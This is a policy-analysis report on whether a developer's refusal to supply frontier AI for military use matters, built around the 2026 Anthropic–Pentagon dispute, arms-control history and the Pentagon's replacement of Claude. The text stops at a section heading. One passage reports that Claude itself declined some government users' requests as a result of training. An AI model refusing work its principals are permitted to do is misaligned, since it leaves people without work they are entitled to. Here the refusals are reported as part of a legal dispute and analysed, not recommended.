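# The claim that governments will get frontier AI for military use anyway, and whether a developer's refusal matters

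## The argument and the dispute that put it to the test

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, currently those behind products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. The US military buys such models from private developers and uses them for work like intelligence analysis and operational planning. Some of these companies, and some of their employees, have objected to part or all of this work. A common reply, which this report calls the inevitability argument, is that governments will acquire frontier AI for military use whatever an individual developer does, so a developer who refuses achieves nothing.

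People usually state only parts of the argument. After several scientists and engineers resigned from Google DeepMind over the company's military contracts, Cameron Chell, chief executive of the drone maker Draganfly, said he admired their position but called it "beyond naive to assume that our adversaries are not pushing forward", as Dennis (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineers Quit Over Military AI*. In February 2026, Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since 2025), told executives of Anthropic, which was refusing to allow certain uses of Claude, that he "had many other vendors to choose from", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

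Put together as strongly as possible, the argument runs like this:

1. Governments want frontier AI for military use, and they will go on wanting it.
2. If one developer refuses to supply it, another will supply an adequate substitute.
3. If no developer will, the state can compel one to, or build its own model.
4. So one developer's refusal does not change what the military can do.
5. An act that changes nothing is pointless, and this one is worse than pointless, because the developer gives up whatever influence it had over how the military uses AI.

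Steps 1 to 4 are empirical, as is the question in step 5 of whether a supplier has any influence to lose. The first half of step 5 is normative.

The claim about demand looks the safest of the five. A government that turned down a capable model for some military task, or adopted one and later gave it up, would count against it. General demand for AI doesn't settle the matter, because a military can want AI for office work without wanting it to pick targets. One person familiar with the Pentagon's negotiations told Axios, in *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, that staff on unclassified systems would use the models to make PowerPoint slides a bit faster.

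The argument depends mostly on its claim about substitutes, and especially on the word "adequate". Claude was the only frontier model on the military's classified systems when Hegseth spoke of his many other vendors. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September, a senior official said about 90% of that work had moved to other models. This record fits the premise if a substitute can take up to a year, but fits it badly if the substitute must be available at once. A long delay would count against the premise, as would a replacement that did the job worse or whose supplier forbade the same uses.

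If a government has no good substitute for a developer's model, it can try to compel the developer to supply it. Hegseth threatened this in the same meeting, saying he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the US government order companies to supply what national defense requires, to make Anthropic provide Claude without restrictions. If the other vendors were as good, he had little need for the threat, though it may have been only a bargaining move. He then carried out his other threat and excluded the company. Excluding a supplier punishes it, and perhaps frightens others, but it doesn't deliver the product, so the dispute is weaker evidence about the state's power to compel than its intensity might suggest. Evidence against premise 3 would be a court that blocked such an order, or a model that fell behind because its developers would not keep working on it. A government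 model far worse than the commercial ones would be evidence against the other half of the premise.

Step 4 is a claim about counterfactual effect, the difference between what happens if someone refuses and what would have happened otherwise. It doesn't follow from the first three premises as easily as it seems to, because all three could be true and a refusal could still delay the military by six months or leave it with a worse tool. Any such difference large enough to matter would count against step 4.

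Measurement alone cannot refute the idea that an act without effects is pointless. Someone who thinks people have reason to keep out of a wrong that will happen anyway rejects that idea on moral grounds, so the disagreement has to be argued morally. The last two steps also don't match, because step 4 is about what the military can do, while step 5 requires an act that changes nothing at all. A refusal might leave the military's capabilities unchanged and still affect the terms other suppliers ask for or what legislators decide to regulate. The claim about lost influence depends on whether developers who stayed obtained limits that they would not have obtained from outside.

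### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contracts of up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (*CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies*, 2025). Rosen points out in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that Anthropic's terms for military users already forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and that the administration accepted them at the time.

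That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to agree, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly declined. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced a supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers national security systems, which allows the government to exclude it. OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon within hours.

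The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic brought two lawsuits. It won one in August and lost the other in September. *US Federal Government And Anthropic* (Harris and Cho) concludes that the Pentagon may continue removing Claude from its systems. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case it lost, and the government opposed that request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it. Anthropic enters December 2026 shut out of the Pentagon's war-related work, with its legal challenge unfinished.

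The Pentagon argues that officials accountable to the public must decide how the military uses a lawful tool, because a supplier that can forbid lawful uses could put troops at risk during an operation. Anthropic argues that today's models are too unreliable to select and attack targets without human involvement, and that AI makes possible mass surveillance of Americans that is legal only because the law has not caught up.

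The two sides disagree about how much Anthropic was refusing. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations for the Pentagon, complained on CNBC in November that the company's terms rule out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those restrictions are much wider than the two exceptions in the court record. Michael may have meant Anthropic's ordinary terms of service, or the two sides may have read the exceptions differently. Some evidence supports the second possibility. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), gave weight to a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude from an ongoing operation overseas. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, looking at what seems to be the same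 episode, recorded as undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon Anthropic had no objection.

### Using AI, having the best AI, and setting the terms

"Governments will get frontier AI anyway" can mean that militaries will use AI in some form, that they will get the best models, or that they will get them on whatever terms they choose. People who argue about military AI often fail to distinguish these meanings, and they use the ample evidence that armies are adopting AI to support the much stronger claim that no supplier can attach conditions.

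In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth ordered the whole military to become an "AI-first" force. He dealt separately with access to models and limits on their use. He told officials to arrange with vendors for the latest models to reach the troops within 30 days of public release, and to treat this as a primary criterion in choosing what to buy. In a passage on "responsible AI", he wrote that the Pentagon must use models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. He gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

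An "any lawful use" clause lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, regardless of the supplier's own usage policy. How much a supplier gives up by signing therefore depends on what the law forbids, and in the two areas Anthropic cared about, surveillance and autonomous weapons, it forbids less than one might expect. Amodei (2026) writes in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can assemble them into a picture of any person's life, for the whole population at once. On weapons, Rosen notes that the Pentagon's requirement to test lethal autonomous systems rigorously before deployment is internal policy with no statute behind it. The Pentagon could rewrite it without asking Congress, and the clause would then cover whatever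 the new version allowed.

None of this matters for making slides, and the companies readily accepted the clause for unclassified systems. They found it much harder to accept for classified networks, where the work includes planning real operations.

The 2026 dispute was narrower than these three claims. The parties disagreed about the terms of military use, but none of them contested that the military would use AI. Anthropic had put its models on classified networks before any other frontier developer, and Amodei wrote that even fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" once they are reliable.

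To hold out for its terms, the Pentagon gave up the models of one of the leading developers, which shows that a government's wish for the best AI can conflict with its wish for unconditional AI. Michael told reporters in September that the lead in this industry changes every month, maybe every week. He meant it as a reason to buy from several companies at once, and it is a good one, but it also implies that a buyer who rules out one of the leaders will sometimes go without the best model available. Officials seem to have recognized this quickly. In April, weeks after the designation, senior White House officials were discussing with Amodei how to work together on Mythos, a new Anthropic model with unusual skill at finding software vulnerabilities. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was already deploying it, according to news reports that the U.S. District Court for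 the Northern District of California cites.

### Full and partial refusal

A developer can decline to supply a military at all (full refusal) or supply it but forbid certain uses (partial refusal). The DeepMind engineers who resigned refused fully, as individuals. Google came close to a full refusal on a single project in 2018, when it withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon program for analyzing drone footage with AI, after a damaging internal fight. Anthropic's refusal in 2026 was partial. Amodei wrote that the company strongly preferred to keep serving the Pentagon with its two exceptions, and that if the Pentagon chose to drop Claude, Anthropic would help it move to another provider.

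A supplier can refuse some uses of its model by contract, by training, or by both. A contract depends on the customer keeping its word. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy on the Pentagon and could not directly see how the military was using Claude. With training, the model itself declines certain requests, whatever the contract says. Government users had run into such refusals more than once, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit gave those refusals heavy weight when it upheld the exclusion.

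Some of the Pentagon's supporters object less to a full refusal than to a sale with restrictions, even though a full refusal leaves the military with nothing. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in court, said in the AFPI response to the August ruling that a company may decline the government's business but cannot embed itself in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". This is a serious objection about dependence, because a customer can plan around a supplier it never had. Amodei's answer, in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), was that the exceptions covered broad areas of use and gave Anthropic no part in operational decisions. Michael disputed that too, saying in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real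 time to get an exception to one of the red lines.

The inevitability argument is also harder to make against a partial refusal. A full refusal was futile if the military got an equivalent model from someone else, but a partial refusal was futile only if that model also came without the conditions. That is less clear, since OpenAI and Google both have contract language on the same two subjects.

The charge that refusing throws away influence also fits a partial refusal badly. Anthropic had kept supplying the Pentagon, and its two conditions were an attempt to use the influence that the argument tells developers to keep. The Pentagon expelled it for trying, which suggests that a supplier has only as much influence as the customer will tolerate. It is hard to say how much the Pentagon would have tolerated in this case. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the designation letter, Michael wrote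 in an email to Amodei about the latest draft of the contract language, "I think we are very close here."

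## Why governments seek frontier AI, and when states have held back

People who accept the first premise of the inevitability argument, that military demand for frontier AI will last, usually point to competition between states. A state that is early to adopt a technology with a potential military advantage may win wars, or win concessions without fighting. Its rivals notice this or fear it, so they adopt the technology too, even if they would have preferred that nobody have it. States that continue to abstain risk losing the power to decide much.

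The political scientist Allan Dafoe calls this mechanism military-economic adaptationism in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He argues that military and economic competition restrict the paths open to a society, and that how tightly they do so depends mainly on the scale of analysis. Competition leaves little room for choice over decades and across many states, but much more depends on the people involved over a year or two inside one ministry. The mechanism therefore works best for predictions such as that most armies will use AI by 2050, and is not much help in judging whether the Pentagon could get Claude in 2026 without Anthropic's two exceptions.

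Whether two rival states both adopt a technology depends on what each stands to gain or lose. If neither adopts it, each scores zero. A state that adopts alone gains *g*, and a state that abstains while its rival adopts loses *l*. If both adopt, each loses *c* through expense, accidents and a greater danger of war. Adopting is the better choice whatever the rival does only if *g* is positive and *l* is larger than *c*. When both conditions hold, both states end up at minus *c* although they would be better off at zero, which is roughly what people mean by an arms race. But if falling behind does a state less harm than adopting too (*l* smaller than *c*), it does better to abstain when its rival adopts. These values also differ from use to use. For the same AI model, *g* might be large for searching satellite images and negative for launching nuclear weapons.

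Some evidence suggests that competition speeds up adoption. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that countries adopt new technology partly to avoid attack or coercion by others. They studied technology in general, so their evidence about weapons is indirect. Competition is also not enough on its own. Gunpowder technology came from China and armies throughout Eurasia used it expertly, yet Europeans dominated it by the 1700s. Hoffman, in *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, finds that competition alone cannot explain why Europeans developed it further than anyone else.

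### Karp's "Oppenheimer moment"

The best-known popular version of the argument comes from Alexander Karp, chief executive of Palantir, whose software the US and allied militaries use for target selection and mission planning. In *Our Oppenheimer Moment*, Karp (2023) compared AI with the atomic bomb and rejected calls to halt AI development. He wrote that America's adversaries will not stop for "theatrical debates" about military technology and "will proceed." He acknowledged that his company had a stake in the question. He also wanted some limits, including regulation to keep AI programs from connecting themselves to power grids and defense networks.

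Karp offered no evidence about what the adversaries were doing, and his own analogy shows why such evidence matters. He praised the 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to look into an atomic weapon. Fear of a German bomb prompted the letter, and that fear was reasonable at the time. But by the end of 1944, Allied intelligence officers had found that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb, and the American project continued anyway.

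The essay is also hard to reconcile with the idea that refusing is pointless. Karp complained that Silicon Valley engineers would optimize advertisements but would not write software for the Marines, and he feared that this reluctance would cost the country its military edge. That fear makes sense only if reluctance has effects. Karp treats it as certain that adversaries will get military AI, but he presents whether the United States gets it as depending on engineers' cooperation. Someone could argue that a mass refusal would be dangerous while a single one is harmless, but Karp doesn't make that argument.

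Critics have also attacked the goal of the race. An opinion article in Common Dreams notes that predictions of permanent American nuclear superiority turned out to be wishful thinking, and expects the same of AI weapons. That is a reason to doubt that anyone can win the race for good, but not to expect governments to stop competing, since repeatedly losing a lead gives them a reason to keep buying AI weapons.

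### What governments are asking for

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $102.5 billion for "next generation technology and autonomy" in the 2027 fiscal year. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) assigns $53.6 billion of this to drones and defenses against them, and $46 billion to "sovereign" AI infrastructure, mostly computing centers that the government would own. These centers would replace chip clusters that various offices had bought piecemeal. They would include a central training site, which could matter if the government tried to get around a supplier's refusal by building its own models. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) adds $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems.

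Most of the drone money would go on physical equipment. The Pentagon requested $16.9 billion to buy unmanned systems and expand the industry that makes them, $14.4 billion to defend against enemy ones, and only $4.5 billion for the software and interfaces that let autonomous systems work together. A small drone can't carry the hardware that a frontier model runs on, so although the drone request is good evidence that the military wants autonomy, it only weakly suggests demand for the best model from OpenAI or Google. The computing request is more relevant. FedScoop, reporting on a $29.5 billion plan for AI supercomputers that probably overlaps with the $46 billion, notes that the Pentagon is hurrying to bring commercial models into battle management and threat detection.

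Congress has not provided most of this money. The administration had put all $102.5 billion into a $350 billion package it hoped to pass by reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve certain budget measures by simple majority. House Republicans offered $60 billion for defense in July, and the Senate held no vote before the November elections (Mesa, 2026, *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"*). The Democrats won those elections and take control of Congress in January. On 5 December the White House budget director, Russell Vought, acknowledged that reconciliation was no longer the plan for next year, though he still hoped to reach the same total through "different vehicles" (Defense Daily, *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path To Get $1.5 Trillion Defense*).

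Senate appropriators moved part of the package into the regular defense bill. MeriTalk reports that the bill has $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, and lists nothing in place of the $46 billion for computing. The senators seem to have objected mainly to the method of payment. In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, they complained that one-time money cannot sustain programs that need steady funding, and they listed drone technology among the areas where they were increasing the administration's regular request. Still, $6.2 billion is far less than $53.6 billion, and a legislature that provides so much less money slows the military down whatever its reasons.

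American demand for military AI is strong and comes from both parties. In June, Emil Michael said that if the package failed, the Pentagon would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect its spending on cheap autonomous ones (Smith, 2026, *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*). On 5 December, Pete Hegseth asked Congress to help American companies "leapfrog in superintelligence or risk peril", as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*. In July 2025, the House armed services committee voted 55 to 2, and its Senate counterpart 26 to 1, for defense bills with measures to speed up or coordinate AI adoption, according to Mintz's *AI Implications In Senate And House Committees' Versions Of FY 2026 NDAA* (2025). Those votes were on whole bills, but they make it unlikely that a change of majority will end the demand.

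Hegseth is also planning a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the spread of robotic and autonomous systems through the armed forces. He announced it in September, citing Ukraine as evidence that an army needs a system built to adapt more than it needs any one type of drone, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. A memo of 3 December calls for a nominee to lead it by early January and for the command to be established by next October. The chair of the House Armed Services Committee has signaled doubts, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. The president can create the command without Congress, but its commander would need Senate confirmation and its special budget powers may need a new law. The doubts in Congress don't amount to opposition to the idea. The Senate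 Armed Services Committee has drafted a similar robotics command of its own, with weaker buying powers, as National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains.

China's military is also seeking capable models. Reuters reported in October 2025 that a dozen procurement notices from the People's Liberation Army that year mentioned models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and that the state-owned arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle that ran on one. DeepSeek releases open-weight models, meaning that it publishes the trained parameters and anyone can run them without its consent. Some American models are also open-weight. In 2024 Reuters found that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted one of them, Meta's Llama, for intelligence work, although Meta's license forbade military use. These reports support Karp's general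 point that China is proceeding, for which his essay lacked this kind of evidence. They don't establish what Chinese troops actually use or whether it works.

In January 2026, France's Ministry of the Armed Forces announced an agreement with Mistral, a French developer, that gives the forces access to Mistral's models on infrastructure under French control. Mistral's models were not the strongest in the world, so France seems to have accepted somewhat worse AI to avoid depending on a foreign company. France's demand for military AI is still strong, but the claim that "governments will get the best models" does not accurately describe it.

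### Buying AI and absorbing it

A military may take a long time to benefit much from a technology it has bought. *Engines of Power*, by Jeffrey Ding and Dafoe, compares AI with electricity and argues that technologies with so many uses change armies broadly but late, partly through the civilian economy. According to The Dupuy Institute, the military historian Trevor Dupuy thought that armies assimilate new weapons successfully only with the right leadership and close coordination between the economy, science and the military. Without these, he expected the enemy's ingenuity to cancel much of the gain.

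There are signs of this friction now. Senate appropriators found that almost a year after Congress passed a law giving the Pentagon extra money in 2025, the department had committed only half of it. The Pentagon's budget overview lists data, talent and models among the foundations of military AI that it has yet to finish building. Even in Ukraine, where the pressure to adopt is intense, drones that need little or no human control still fall short of their promise, Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, said in late November (Defense Daily, *Former Ukrainian Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy*).

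Someone who believes adoption is inevitable can accept all of this, because it concerns only how quickly governments adopt the technology. A more serious objection is that states have sometimes given up weapons they could have had.

### The ban on blinding lasers

By the early 1990s several countries were developing lasers that could blind soldiers. The US Army was working on a rifle-mounted laser that targeted enemy optics and could also blind people, and China's Norinco was offering a portable blinding laser for sale. This looks like the start of an arms race, and the United States had long opposed a ban. But in September 1995 the Pentagon renounced lasers designed to blind people permanently, and the Army soon canceled its own system. In October states meeting in Vienna adopted a protocol banning the use and transfer of such weapons. China, Russia and the United States all joined it later.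 Armies have not used blinding lasers on any large scale since.

The ban covers only lasers specifically designed to permanently blind the unaided eye. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and disable enemy sensors, even if these sometimes blind someone by accident. They also had many other ways to put a soldier out of action, and the Red Cross and others had made the prospect of thousands of blinded veterans hard to defend. Armies therefore gave up little by accepting the ban, which means *g* in the arithmetic above was small to begin with.

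The blinding-laser case is evidence that rival states can abandon one use of a technology before that use spreads, while keeping the technology itself. Anthropic's two exceptions are similar in form. But the case is poor evidence that states would give up a use they thought decisive. Cheating would also be much easier to hide with autonomous drones than with blinding lasers. A laser built to blind people is a distinct object, but a drone that picks its own targets may differ only in software from one that waits for a human to approve them.

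### Biological weapons after 1969

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and confine its research to defense. He did not wait for the Soviet Union, even though the American program was large and had been running since the Second World War. His officials had concluded that the weapons were slow and unpredictable and added little to the nuclear arsenal. Biological weapons could also give poorer states a cheap means of mass killing, so the United States had an interest in discrediting them. It could accept being behind in this field because its nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack.

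Three years later the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed a convention that banned the weapons. The Soviet government then secretly expanded its program, largely through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Russia did not admit the leak until 1992.

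This case is about the best historical support for the inevitability argument's claim about what rivals do. A major power signed a treaty and violated it for nearly two decades, and for much of that time Western governments could not be sure what was happening. The case is a serious objection to the view that signing a ban on some military use of AI would alone be enough to bind China or Russia.

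Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons counts against the argument in another way, because the United States kept to it without needing Soviet compliance and suffered no obvious military harm. The Soviet response also shows the danger of acting on assumptions about a rival. Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues thought Nixon's announcement was a trick and believed that the Americans were continuing in secret. Americans who worried about a Soviet program were right, but the Soviet scientists were wrong about the American one, and their belief helped to justify one of the largest weapons programs of the century.

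Unlike biological weapons, frontier AI is useful for logistics, translation and defending computer networks, so governments are unlikely to renounce it the way Nixon renounced anthrax. The comparison works better for particular uses of AI that are unreliable or that a military could do without.

States can also return to weapons they have given up. The United States never joined the 1997 treaty against antipersonnel landmines, but it gradually stopped deploying them and reduced its stockpile. Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028. The U.S. Wanted Slower Talks* uses this case to suggest that a binding rule can influence even countries outside it. In 2025, however, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty, citing the threat from Russia. Their decision fits the competitive mechanism, which predicts that governments will reconsider giving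 up a weapon when being without it becomes riskier.

### The Geneva decision on autonomous weapons

The protocol on blinding lasers is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Diplomats have spent years trying to use the same convention to regulate weapons that select and kill targets without a human making the final decision. On 21 November 2026, the convention's 128 member countries agreed in Geneva to "elaborate" an instrument on such weapons by 2028. They did not agree to negotiate a treaty, and the instrument may not be legally binding.

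Banner and Backbone, drawing on reports by several news organizations, describes how the wording came about. Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly. The chair proposed two years of negotiations on a binding protocol. The United States proposed five more years of expert work toward a nonbinding instrument, arguing that existing humanitarian law covers these weapons and that governments can update voluntary rules faster as technology changes. It also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians. Diplomats accused Russia of stalling with procedural objections. Because the convention works by consensus, the final text kept the two-year deadline and dropped the word "negotiate".

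By the time of the Vienna meeting in 1995, the United States had decided it could do without blinding lasers. In 2026, by contrast, the United States, Russia and Israel all opposed a binding rule on autonomous weapons, and the United States at least is preparing to field more of them. The Army's October guidance, as National Law Review summarizes it, calls for faster fielding of "autonomous fires" by fiscal year 2028. The term may include systems in which a human approves each strike, but a government wouldn't write such guidance for a capability it expected to give up. The Geneva talks could still produce a rule, but they give little reason to expect one that the main military powers dislike.

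### Which uses governments want

Demand for military AI is unlikely to fade. It has support in both American parties, rival and allied countries share it, and it has survived a budget fight that went badly for the Pentagon. The first premise of the inevitability argument looks sound for intelligence analysis, planning, logistics and cyber operations, where a better model plainly helps and few governments see a reason to abstain.

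It is much less safe to assume that governments want frontier AI for every use a contract might cover. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, so the two main competitors say there is at least one military task they don't want to hand to a machine. The evidence is mixed for the uses that Anthropic and the Pentagon disputed in 2026. During their negotiations the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans and did not want AI for weapons that operate without human involvement. If he meant it, the Pentagon gave up a leading supplier to keep permission for things it did not plan to do. But its drone budget and its position in Geneva suggest that it is more interested in such weapons than Parnell said.

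## How a military replaces a supplier that refuses

The second premise of the inevitability argument is that when one developer refuses, another will provide an adequate substitute. The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026 is the best test of this so far, because officials, contractors and reporters made enough dated statements for outsiders to follow the replacement month by month.

In February the Pentagon already had contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI and used their models on unclassified systems, but none of those models could immediately take over Claude's classified work. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) quotes a Pentagon official who conceded that "the other model companies are just behind" in specialized government applications. xAI won approval for classified settings the week Trump ordered agencies to drop Anthropic, according to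 Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026), but replacing a model takes more than approval.

### What replacement involves

A replacement model has to be about as capable as the old one and run on a cloud that the military trusts with secret data. Hosting partly explains why Claude got onto classified networks first. According to Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools*, a defense official said Claude was the easiest model to deploy on Amazon's cloud, which provides the largest part of the Pentagon's shared cloud for warfighting. Google ran Gemini on its own cloud, xAI had partnered with Oracle, and OpenAI worked mainly with Microsoft. Moving a model from one company's machines to another's can undo months of work.

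The Pentagon also has to certify the new system. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months (Air Force Times, 2026).

Replacing a model also means reworking the software that other contractors have built around it. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence, and the military uses it to find and choose targets. Palantir had arranged to use Anthropic's models in the second half of 2024, according to Judson, Wingrove and Eastland in *Trump directs US government agencies to stop using Anthropic products*. By 2026 Maven contained many prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Palantir would therefore have to rebuild parts of Maven as well as swap the model, a person familiar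 with the matter told Reuters (*Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*, 2026). The military's own operators also had to reconfigure the data they fed into the model, rethink how they shared data with intelligence agencies that relied on Claude, and check that the new model behaved as they expected.

Finally, users have to start again with an unfamiliar tool. Defense One's *Pentagon’s war on Anthropic based on ‘dubious’ legal thinking and ideology* (2026) reports a defense official's remark that the military had spent hundreds of hours training Claude. The official also said that a model a command has trained with its own combat data will outperform a rival for that reason alone. It isn't clear whether the official meant technical retraining of the model or long practice with it. Either way, the first supplier has an advantage that a rival can't gain by releasing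 a better model.

Most of these obstacles have little to do with how good the rival models are, and the government can reduce some of them. The Pentagon sets its own certification rules and can speed up the process. It must have done so in 2026, because the whole replacement took less time than Saunders expected certification alone to take. It had much less power to speed up the rebuilding of Maven.

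### From February to October

Before the break, people familiar with the dispute told Defense One that the military would need at least three months, and possibly twelve or more, to regain such a powerful tool on its classified networks. On 27 February Hegseth allowed six months for the replacement. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, so the Pentagon had to replace its main classified model during a war.

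On 5 March Amodei promised that Anthropic would keep supplying its models at nominal cost, with support from its engineers, for as long as the transition required and the government permitted. The Pentagon therefore never had to cope with a sudden loss of Claude. A developer that switched off its models overnight would have been a much harder test of the claim that governments will get frontier AI anyway. It would also have taken a serious legal risk, because Trump had threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it did not cooperate with the handover.

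The Pentagon began testing rival models at the start of March, but on 17 March its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products in use in Iran (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). Some of the delay was deliberate. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building workflows with Claude, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to prolong the phase-out in the hope of a settlement. Others complied and lost time, and one official described people going back to Microsoft Excel to search large datasets by hand.

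On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which owns xAI, to deploy AI on its secret and most highly classified networks. It added Oracle a few hours later. Not all eight were substitutes for Claude. Emil Michael described the group as a mix of proprietary model developers, open-source suppliers and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, and only Google, OpenAI and xAI had been among the Pentagon's frontier suppliers the year before. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that some of the contracts were also unfinished and that the Pentagon gave no date for when the models would be available.

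Progress on the unclassified side was also slower than officials had hoped. In February, a defense official expected more frontier models to be widely available before summer on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal for its more than three million personnel and contractors. Google's Gemini was the portal's only frontier model until the end of August. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and xAI's Grok were added on 31 August.

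Hegseth's six-month period had ended four days earlier. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. On 5 October a Pentagon official told the BBC that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". The replacement took a little over seven months.

Accounts of the final months conflict. Michael said on 10 September that all the work on Maven had moved "months ago". The BBC's sources, who included former defense officials and contractors, said the department was still using Claude around the end of September for intelligence analysis and for operations against Iran, and several said Claude was part of Maven (*Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, MyJoyOnline's reprint of the BBC story).

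Both sides may be partly right. Palantir could have made another model the default in Maven while some analysts kept using Claude, and by Michael's own figure a tenth of the classified work had not moved. But the change he dated to "months ago" can't have been very long ago, because in late May The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026) still described the military as relying heavily on Claude within Maven, and the Pentagon was testing the rivals on a separate platform. Michael also had an interest in making the change look quick and easy. The BBC's sources were mostly anonymous, and some may have wanted Claude back, but the Pentagon announced the end of Claude's use only after the BBC had asked why it was continuing. The military probably used Claude for longer, and more widely, than Michael's remarks implied.

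### Claude in the Iran war, and Mythos

The Pentagon used Claude for important work while trying to get rid of it. Startmag, citing a Washington Post report, describes Claude as central to the campaign in which American forces struck up to 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, with Maven providing intelligence analysis and targeting. According to the BBC's sources, analysts passed data from Maven to Claude and other language models to identify possible targets, and officials often used the system to prepare one-page briefs for their superiors. The public does not know how much Claude influenced the choice of particular targets.

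This wartime use is strong evidence against the claim that a substitute was ready in February. The Pentagon had just declared Claude a danger to national security systems, so it had good reason to stop using the model if another could do the same job. Before the break, an official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) predicted that disentangling would be an "enormous pain." Yet a defense official told Defense One that losing Claude would not affect operations, because Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East, had many other AI tools. Both statements can be true if Claude saved a lot of labor but the command could still fight without it.

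A BBC source said that Pentagon employees used Anthropic's tools, including Mythos, throughout the dispute. In May Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" because it was particularly good at finding and patching vulnerabilities, and said the whole government was handling it. Some experts thought Mythos was far ahead of its competitors, but Michael expected rivals to release models with similar capabilities every month or two.

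He may have been right about the rivals, but the government did not wait for them. When one of Anthropic's models could do something that other models apparently could not, officials allowed its use despite the ban, and they may still be doing so. On 20 November, Michael was asked whether the Pentagon used Claude at all. According to Freedom Bunker, he answered that it did not use Claude for "war activities", for its supply chain or for "those things that they refuse to do". That answer is narrower than the October statement, also sent to MeriTalk, that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products.

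### The quality of the replacements

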